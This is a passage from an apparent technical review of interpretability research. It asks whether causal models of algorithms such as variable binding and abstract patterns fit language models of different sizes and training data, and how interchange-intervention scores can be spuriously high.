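The result for 200 examples is the least informative. Those networks learned their training examples but failed on new ones, so they had not learned a general algorithm. The results for vocabulary size are much stronger because Li and Webb measured the flip rate when each network first reached 95% accuracy, so the networks did the task about equally well. Only those with larger vocabularies had an abstract role that the intervention could change.

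Repetition in the training data may explain this. With 50 words and two patterns, only 4,900 three-word examples are possible, so each one appears about 400 times in a training set of 2 million prompts. A network could memorize which pattern each example follows. With 500 words, 499,000 examples are possible, and each appears only about four times.

The jump from 5% to 95% with more patterns is harder to interpret because the ten patterns were also longer, with five words instead of three.

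In another experiment, some words appeared only in role A during training and others only in role B. As the share of such words rose from none to all, the flip rate fell from 98% to near 0%, although the networks still solved prompts like those in training. Part of this fall may be because the team measured flips on prompts with the roles reversed, which networks trained on fixed roles with a small vocabulary often got wrong even without an intervention.

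A network could have an abstract variable and still show a low flip rate, because the intervention changes the activations at only one word. A network that identifies the pattern at the end of the prompt, rather than at that word, could score 0%.

Training time also mattered. When training continued long after the networks with vocabularies of 50 and 100 had solved the task, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. Someone testing such a network would therefore find an abstract role only late in training, even though its accuracy was already high much earlier.

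The abstract role didn't depend on the transformer architecture. A plain feed-forward network with no attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it took about 40,000 steps to learn the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. The intervention was less precise in this network because it has no separate vector for each word, so the team had to change its whole hidden vector. Three transformers with modified attention or weight sharing scored between 90% and 100%.

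Data had a similar effect in a task that required binding entities to attributes. The flip rate for binding IDs was 100% when any word could be an entity or an attribute, but 44% when every word had a fixed role.

### Two sizes on the same data

Li and Webb also compared two network sizes at a vocabulary of 50. The larger had 12 layers and 86 million parameters, and the smaller had 2 layers and 0.53 million parameters. When each network first solved the task, the flip rate was 0% in the larger and 96% in the smaller.

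This is weaker evidence than it seems that a simple causal model fits larger networks less well, because the larger network did develop the abstract role later, after about 6.5 times as many training steps as it had needed to solve the task. The smaller network took longer to solve the task, but it had the abstract role as soon as it solved it. The team's explanation is that the larger network had enough capacity to solve the task from word statistics first, while the smaller one did not.

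The apparent effect of size therefore depends on when in training the networks are compared. At equal accuracy, the smaller network has the better fit, but with enough training both fit well. The effect probably also depends on the data. With a vocabulary of 500 or more, the larger network's flip rate rose together with its accuracy, so a smaller network could not have done much better. Two network sizes compared at one vocabulary size are too few to show a trend, and the networks differed in both depth and width.

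### Variable binding in LLaMA-13B

Pretrained models can also track variables. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, looked for the parts of LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of x when the model has to work out an expression such as x + y. They searched for components that met two requirements:

- Copying their activations from a prompt with a different value of x should change the answer to that prompt's answer.
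- Copying their activations from a prompt with a different operation, such as subtraction, should leave the answer unchanged.

The search selected nine attention heads and one feed-forward layer out of 1,640 components. On new problems, swapping these ten components met the first requirement 84% of the time and the second 82%. The scores were 84% and 91% on problems with multiplication, which the search had not used. These scores count only the first digit of the answer.

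The second requirement mattered. When the team searched using only the first, the selected components met the first requirement 93% of the time but the second only 11% of the time. These components were mostly in late layers and probably held the final answer rather than the value of x. Components can therefore score high on swaps where the expected output is always the source's answer, even if they hold the wrong variable.

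The prompts in this single-model study assign numbers directly to variables, so the test can't show whether LLaMA-13B follows chains the way the small network does.

### Abstract patterns in 13 pretrained models

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, covered many more sizes. They tested 13 models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, on the same ABA and ABB patterns. Their proposed algorithm has three steps, each carried out by a different kind of attention head:

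1. Symbol abstraction heads label each word in the examples with its role, A or B.
2. Symbolic induction heads predict which role comes next.
3. Retrieval heads find the word that has this role in the unfinished pattern.

To separate the role from the word, the team paired prompts that have the same answer for different reasons. Suppose the base follows ABA and ends with "tree key", while the source follows ABB and ends with "key tree", so the answer to both is "tree". Swapping in the source's role should make the network answer "key", which is wrong for both prompts, while swapping in the source's answer would leave the output as "tree".

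Llama 3.1 70B was right 95% of the time after two examples. A small share of its heads had the predicted effects, and their layers were in the predicted order. All nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families had all three kinds of head and were almost perfectly accurate with ten examples. The four GPT-2 models did poorly, and Yang and colleagues report in their conference slides that symbol abstraction heads rarely emerged in them.

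The team suggests that such mechanisms may emerge only at a certain scale of model or training data. Their results favor training data as the explanation, because GPT-2 models from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters all lacked robust symbol abstraction heads, while even the smallest models in the other families had them. The largest GPT-2 is similar in size to Gemma 2 2B, which has these heads, but the two models come from different developers and were released five years apart.

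The networks that Li and Webb trained strengthen this argument, because they developed symbol abstraction heads with GPT-2 small's settings. A network of that size can therefore learn the first step of the algorithm. However, their networks had to learn only this task, while GPT-2 small has to use the same number of parameters for everything it learned about English, so size could still matter when many abilities share those parameters. Li and Webb's networks also didn't develop the other two kinds of head. Instead, they applied the pattern by rotating the activations at the last word.

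Yang and colleagues measured how much the swaps changed the logits and counted the heads with significant effects, neither of which measures how often the causal model predicts the output. The study therefore shows that these heads exist in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but not whether the algorithm fits the largest models better or worse than the smaller ones.

### From position to content

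Training data can also replace one simple mechanism with another. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on a retrieval task. Each prompt pairs colors with shapes and then shapes with items, and asks which item goes with a given color. These training prompts contained at most eight objects.

The team used the swaps that Gur-Arieh et al. designed to separate position from content. After training on text alone, the network relied almost entirely on position. The team then continued training with pictures of the colored shapes instead of text descriptions. An object can be anywhere in a picture, so its place in a list no longer helps. When the team returned to text, the network mostly matched the words themselves, and it kept doing so after further training on text. On prompts with more than eight objects, average accuracy rose from 37.2%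 to 69.5%.

Image training accounts for only part of the increase. Before seeing any images, the network had trained on text with filler tokens between the pairs, which by itself raised accuracy to 57.5%. A network with only the filler training still relied mainly on position, so filler alone doesn't explain the change of mechanism. But the image-trained network had also been trained to match colors directly to shapes in text, which may have led it to use content.

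The new mechanism depended on the image encoder (the separate network that turns pictures into vectors) and the random seed. Some networks used the color to find the item, and others used the shape.

The team found a similar but mostly smaller shift in pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared three generations of Qwen with their counterparts that also process images and measured the ratio of content-based to position-based retrieval in the layer with the strongest effect.

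| Generation | Text only | With images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

The text-only versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen 3 differ by 0.60, about as much as the largest difference between a text-only model and its image version. So two generations of models from the same developer can have quite different mixtures of mechanisms, even when the models are nearly the same size.

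### Which size comparisons this affects

If data and training time can produce, remove or replace an abstract mechanism at a fixed size, differences between models trained on different data may not be due to size. This applies to the rise that Feng and Steinhardt reported from small Pythia models to large LLaMA models, and to the difference between GPT-2 and newer families in the tests of abstract patterns. Similar scores across families don't rule out an effect of size either. If larger models were harder to describe but newer training data made them easier to describe, the two effects could cancel out. This could have happened in the benchmark where DAS found the position of the correct option about equally well in Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

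*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three models on sentences that say where two people live. Each model uses about 1 billion parameters per token, though OLMoE has 7 billion in total. Pythia 1B gave the right city 49% of the time, OLMo 1B 79% and OLMoE 91%. Heads that attend to the previous token mattered most in OLMo and OLMoE but not in Pythia. Since Pythia often failed the task, this difference could reflect its lower ability rather than a different way of solving the task.

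Comparisons within Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 are safer than comparisons between them, but models of different sizes in the same family may still differ in their training data or amount of training. Such differences could in principle produce the shift towards position in larger Qwen2.5 models, since image training moved retrieval away from position without any change in size.

Data diversity can't explain differences between Pythia models, because every size was trained on the same text in the same order. The steady scores for subject–verb agreement and the similar roles of attention heads in IOI are therefore better evidence about size than any comparison between families. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examines sequence copying in five sizes of Pythia. Its automated search found different circuits for common and rare words, but these were largely interchangeable. The connections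 found in most of the circuits were enough to reach at least 99% of a full circuit's accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

Pythia models trained on exactly the same text may still be at different stages of learning a task, because larger networks often learn it sooner. A large model might still be using word statistics where a longer-trained version would have an abstract variable. Researchers can check for this by repeating the interventions on checkpoints saved earlier in training, as Tigges and colleagues did for IOI. If the fit is still changing at the end of training, the final scores are weak evidence of how size affects it in the long run.

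Even a consistent result in Pythia would apply only to models trained on Pythia's training text. To find out how size and data interact, researchers could train networks of five or six sizes on each of several vocabularies and measure the flip rate throughout training. The pattern task needs little enough compute to make this practical, and the experiment would include the two sizes already tested.

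## Whether a high score can be spurious, and whether size makes that likelier

If a search can reach a high IIA no matter which algorithm a network uses, the score isn't evidence about the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues proved that with no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. If spurious fits become easier to find as networks grow, the scores of large models overstate the fit, and a flat trend in scores could hide a decline in the real fit.

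### Why any algorithm can fit any network

The theorem has five assumptions:

- One could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
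- The network solves the task.

The team considers these assumptions reasonable for language models. They proved that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding.

The proof builds an alignment map that works like a lookup table. In the network that adds three numbers, each activation vector belongs to a single input, so the map can translate it into a code in which every coordinate identifies the whole input. One coordinate serves as the variable x + y. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 7), then after the swap that coordinate identifies (4, 5, 7) and the others identify (1, 2, 3). No ordinary input produces this mixed code, so the map can translate it back into any activation vector. The causal model predicts 9 + 3 = 12, so the map is built to translate the mixed code into a vector that makes the network output 12.

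The map must also be invertible, so no two codes can share a vector. Each code can always have its own vector because there are only countably many mixed codes, but uncountably many vectors that lead to 12. For a causal model with several variables, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

The rival causal model, which stores y + z, fits just as well. Its map assigns the mixed code to a vector that leads to 1 + 12 = 13. The network is the same in both cases and only the map differs. The network contributes only the last step, from an activation vector to an answer.

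A real search has to learn the map from examples, so the team checked whether the problem arises in practice. One test used small networks trained to follow a known algorithm for deciding whether "(x1 = x2 and x3 = x4) or (x3 = x4 and x5 = x6)" is true. One algorithm evaluates each bracket and combines the results. Another, equivalent algorithm checks whether x3 = x4 and, separately, whether x1 = x2 or x5 = x6.

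With a linear map, IIA in the second layer was almost perfect for the algorithm the team had trained into the network, but only about 0.75 for the other algorithm. When they trained a network on the other algorithm instead, the first scored about 0.65. With a non-linear map, these differences almost disappeared, so the test could identify the right algorithm only when the map was restricted to be linear.

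### Language models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues then tested four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, on IOI. Their causal model has one variable, which records whether the first or second name is repeated, and it outputs the other name. The non-linear map was a small reversible neural network with up to eight layers. Each swap replaced half the dimensions in the language model's middle layer.

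Only the two larger models learned the task. But the non-linear map reached perfect IIA on all four models when their weights were still random. It also fitted the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, though less well than their untrained versions. The team suggests that the activations of very small models end up pointing in similar directions late in training, which makes the information in them harder to reach. Neither the untrained models nor the two small trained ones can do IOI, so spurious fits occur even where the theorem's last assumption fails.

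The team also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. The model began to learn the task at about step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the one before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only later in training. The linear map came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and its IIA changed over training much as the model's accuracy did.

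This suggests the linear map depends on something the model has learned. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. A linear map will miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, and a map flexible enough to find that variable may also find variables the network doesn't have.

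### What happens on new inputs

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a search can learn it or that it will work on new inputs. For example, a lookup table has no entry for an input that wasn't used to build it. Sutter and colleagues make this point themselves and give two pieces of evidence for it.

In the hierarchical equality networks, the causal model that stores the identity of x1 scored about 50% even with a non-linear map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. When the team trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it memorized them and reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above 99% on those same examples. With 1.28 million examples, which were too many for it to memorize, its IIA didn't exceed 55% even on the training set.

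The second comes from the IOI task. In the main test, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. The team repeated the test on the 410-million-parameter model with no names in common between the two sets. They could no longer find a fit in the untrained model, but in the trained model the non-linear map still fitted perfectly and the linear map reasonably well. They ran this check at only one size, so it can't show whether spurious fits carry over to new inputs more often in larger models.

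### The subspace illusion

Some spurious fits carry over to new inputs, and these can arise even with a linear map. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes one kind, extending an earlier debate about swaps along a single direction.

That debate began with *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), in which Makelov, Lange and colleagues combined two directions. The first differs between inputs but has no effect on the output. The second affects the output but is inactive on ordinary inputs. A swap along a direction halfway between them uses the difference along the first to move the activation along the second. In the same way, the diagonal swap in the earlier two-number example changed a number that was 0 in both inputs. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion because the swap depends on a direction that the rest of the network doesn't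 use.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that a genuine variable can also lie partly along directions that later layers don't use. Suppose that one layer represents a variable along the diagonal, with (0, 0) for false and (1, 1) for true, and the next layer uses only the second number. A swap along the diagonal is the natural way to change the variable, although the change to the first number has no further effect. This case differs from the illusion because the second number already varies with the variable in ordinary runs. Atticus Geiger, one of the developers of DAS, is an author of both papers.

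### Parasite features

A parasite feature also combines two directions, one that separates the inputs into two classes and one that steers the output. Unlike in the earlier illusion, the network may use both directions all the time, but for unrelated purposes.

In a made-up example, the first number in an activation is −1 if the sentence's subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. The network continues with "is" if the second number is negative and "are" if it is positive. The base, "The man next to the counter", has the activation (−1, −0.2). The source, "The woman next to the counter", has (1, −0.2). The network continues both with "is".

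Now swap along the direction a = (1, 1)/√2, using the formula for a single direction:

a·s − a·b = 0.8/√2 + 1.2/√2 = 2/√2

b′ = (−1, −0.2) + (2/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 0.8)

The second number is now positive, so the network outputs "are". A causal model in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural predicts this output. But the first number has no effect on the verb. Swapping it alone gives (1, −0.2), and the output stays "is". Replacing the whole vector with the source's also leaves the output as "is".

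The theorem in *Parasite Features* gives conditions under which an invertible linear map can create such a link. The swap turns a difference between base and source along the separating direction into a movement along the steering direction, multiplied by a factor λ. The link works for every pair of inputs if the two directions aren't parallel and some λ satisfies

(M + t) / 2d < λ < g / w

- d is how far each class lies from zero along the separating direction, on opposite sides.
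- w is the largest difference between two inputs of the same class along that direction.
- t is how far from zero an activation has to be along the steering direction to determine the output.
- M is the largest distance from zero that ordinary inputs reach along the steering direction.
- g is the smallest distance between an ordinary input and the threshold t.

The left side makes λ large enough that every swap between classes pushes the activation across the threshold, and the right side keeps it small enough that no swap within a class does. In the example, suppose the first number is always within 0.05 of −1 or 1 and the second is always −0.2. Only the sign matters, so t is close to 0. Any λ between about 0.11 and 2 then works, and the swap above has a λ of 0.5.

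A rotation can't amplify a difference, so the conditions for ordinary DAS are stricter. The classes must be further apart, with d > M + t, and the variation within a class along the two directions must total less than 2g. The example meets these conditions too, so limiting the search to rotations doesn't rule out parasite features.

### Gender, verbs and the carry

To look for parasite features in real language models, the team used a map slightly more flexible than a rotation. This map rotates the activation vector and then applies a linear map to two of the coordinates. The swap replaces one of those two coordinates.

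In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, they trained this map to make a masculine subject lead to a singular verb and a feminine subject to a plural one. English has no such rule, and the model doesn't follow one. Yet swapping the supposed variable strongly affected the verb, even on sentences not used to train the map. A rotation alone had a weaker but noticeable effect, which must also be spurious.

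The team confirmed this by moving activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recording the output at each. The sentences separated by gender along one diagonal, and the verb changed along the other. All the ordinary sentences lay in the region where the output didn't change. With real subject–verb agreement, singular and plural sentences each lay in the region that produces the matching verb, and a single direction could both separate the sentences and steer the output.

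The gender result is harmless because nobody would seriously propose that gender determines the number of an English verb. The carry in two-digit addition is more worrying because it is a plausible variable, and the rotation search in Llama 3.1 8B had failed to find it. With the extra linear step, the search found the carry, and swaps changed the sum by 10 as predicted.

Two further tests indicate that this fit is spurious. First, the team trained the same kind of map to change the answer by other amounts, using the difference between sums with and without a carry. It worked for every number from 1 to 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy. A real carry should change the answer by 10, not by another amount such as 7.

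Second, they deleted the two-dimensional subspace the search found at layer 20. Llama 3.1's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The subspace may therefore matter slightly more than a random one, but the model can add almost perfectly without it.

The deletion test isn't decisive by itself, because other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a deleted one. Llama 3.1 might also store a carry in some non-linear form. The results show that this high score is not evidence for a carry, but they don't rule one out. The stronger reason to doubt a carry is that *Arithmetic in the Wild* found a different mechanism that doesn't need one.

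Parasite features can also pass a test on new words. The team gave Llama 3.1 sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the sentiment. They trained a map to make the topic (food or entertainment) determine the answer. On nouns and adjectives that hadn't appeared in training, swapping the topic made the target answer about 37 times as likely relative to the other answer. The map works on new words because the model represents the topic, even though the topic shouldn't determine the sentiment.

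### Do wider models make spurious fits easier?

CausalGym provides the most direct measurement. It compared two Pythia models with the same depth and found that DAS was better at making the wider one produce arbitrary control words.

The experiments on untrained Pythia models provide little evidence about whether size makes a spurious score more likely, because the non-linear map scored 100% at every size. The number of swapped dimensions also grew with width, from 128 in the smallest model to 512 in the largest. Sutter and colleagues mention that the search in the two smallest models succeeded only with a higher learning rate and higher numerical precision. Spurious fits may be harder to find in narrow models, or the original settings may just have suited the larger ones.

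In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues repeated the gender task in two other models. The table gives the best effect in any layer, measured by the log odds-ratio.

| Model | Rotation | Rotation and linear step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 2.03 | 2.83 |

The extra linear step helped in Qwen2 but not in GPT-2 medium. The team says parasite features might emerge with scale, but leaves the question open. The results don't support either answer. Every effect on this task is spurious, including the rotation's, so whether the smaller or larger model is more prone to spurious fits depends on the measure. The models also come from different families, and the log odds-ratio depends on how confident a model is.

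The rest is inference. In a space with at least 400 dimensions, some direction will almost always separate 400 distinct examples into any two groups, even random ones. Most language models in this literature are wider than 400 dimensions, so a search trained on a few hundred examples could fit arbitrary labels.

However, a direction that separates random groups will usually fail on new inputs. A parasite feature can work on new inputs only if the network represents the separating property consistently. More capable models probably represent more such properties, which would give a search more to exploit. This would result from what the model has learned as much as from its width.

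The theorem's conditions could also become easier or harder to meet as models grow. If larger models separate the classes more cleanly, d rises and w falls, which allows a wider range of λ. If their ordinary activations reach further along the steering direction, M rises and the range may shrink. The paper doesn't report these quantities for models of different sizes.

A good way to measure the trend would be to run the gender task on every Pythia model from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with the same training sentences and the same number of swapped dimensions. All of these models handle real agreement well. Since the right effect is zero at every size, any rise would come from the search or from the models' confidence. Counting how often the preferred verb changes, as IIA does, would reduce the influence of confidence.

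### Checks on a high score

No single check detects every kind of spurious fit.

| Check | Sign of a spurious fit | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Control task with arbitrary answers | The search can produce the arbitrary answers too | A real variable may still be present |
| Same search on an untrained network | The score is high without any training | Misses fits that exploit what the network learned |
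| New names, words or sentence forms | The score collapses | Parasite features can pass |
| Whole-vector swap at the same place | The learned direction has an effect that the whole vector lacks | The whole vector may change other variables as well |
| Deleting the directions found | The network still does the task | Other parts may compensate |
| Geometry of the swapped space | Both classes lie in the same output region | Hard to inspect beyond two or three dimensions |

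IIA can also miss errors when the alignment map is sensible. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than 30 ways of scoring an explanation. They used ten simulated systems with known explanations, including a gas, a computer processor and a small transformer with weights set by a compiler. For each system, they wrote a correct causal model and introduced faults to create incorrect ones.

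Scores based on causal interventions were the most reliable overall, but interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) detected the subtle faults in only two of six experiments. One reason is that IIA checks only the final output, so it can miss errors in the intermediate variables. Another is that it doesn't test whether the parts an explanation leaves out are irrelevant.

The team's measure, causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six faults. It sets variables to chosen values in both the causal model and the system, then averages the difference between the resulting values. In some trials, it also scrambles the parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Versions without this scrambling missed two faults.

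CAE would be harder to use on a large language model. It requires a map that converts activations into the values of each variable and back, whereas DAS only finds where a variable is. The rest of the residual stream also contains information the model needs for the task, so scrambling it would probably disrupt the output even if the explanation were right.

Méloux and colleagues also measured how many interventions it takes to expose a wrong explanation. They compiled transformers of increasing size that rank the items in a list of 2 to 15 tokens. The wrong explanation failed only when the first token was the smallest, which happens less often in longer lists. The number of interventions needed was roughly 2.5 times the length of the list. This number depended on how rare the error was, not on the depth or width of the network.

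A small test can therefore miss rare errors at any model size. If 1% of swaps would expose an error, a test needs about 300 random swaps for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With 50 swaps, the number of test questions in Mueller and colleagues' color task, the chance is about 40%.

This suggests that a wrong explanation isn't inherently harder to expose in a larger network if the alignment map is fixed. But Méloux and colleagues wrote their maps by hand, so their result doesn't cover spurious maps found by a search. They also acknowledge that CAE can't rule out a map made complicated enough to pass.
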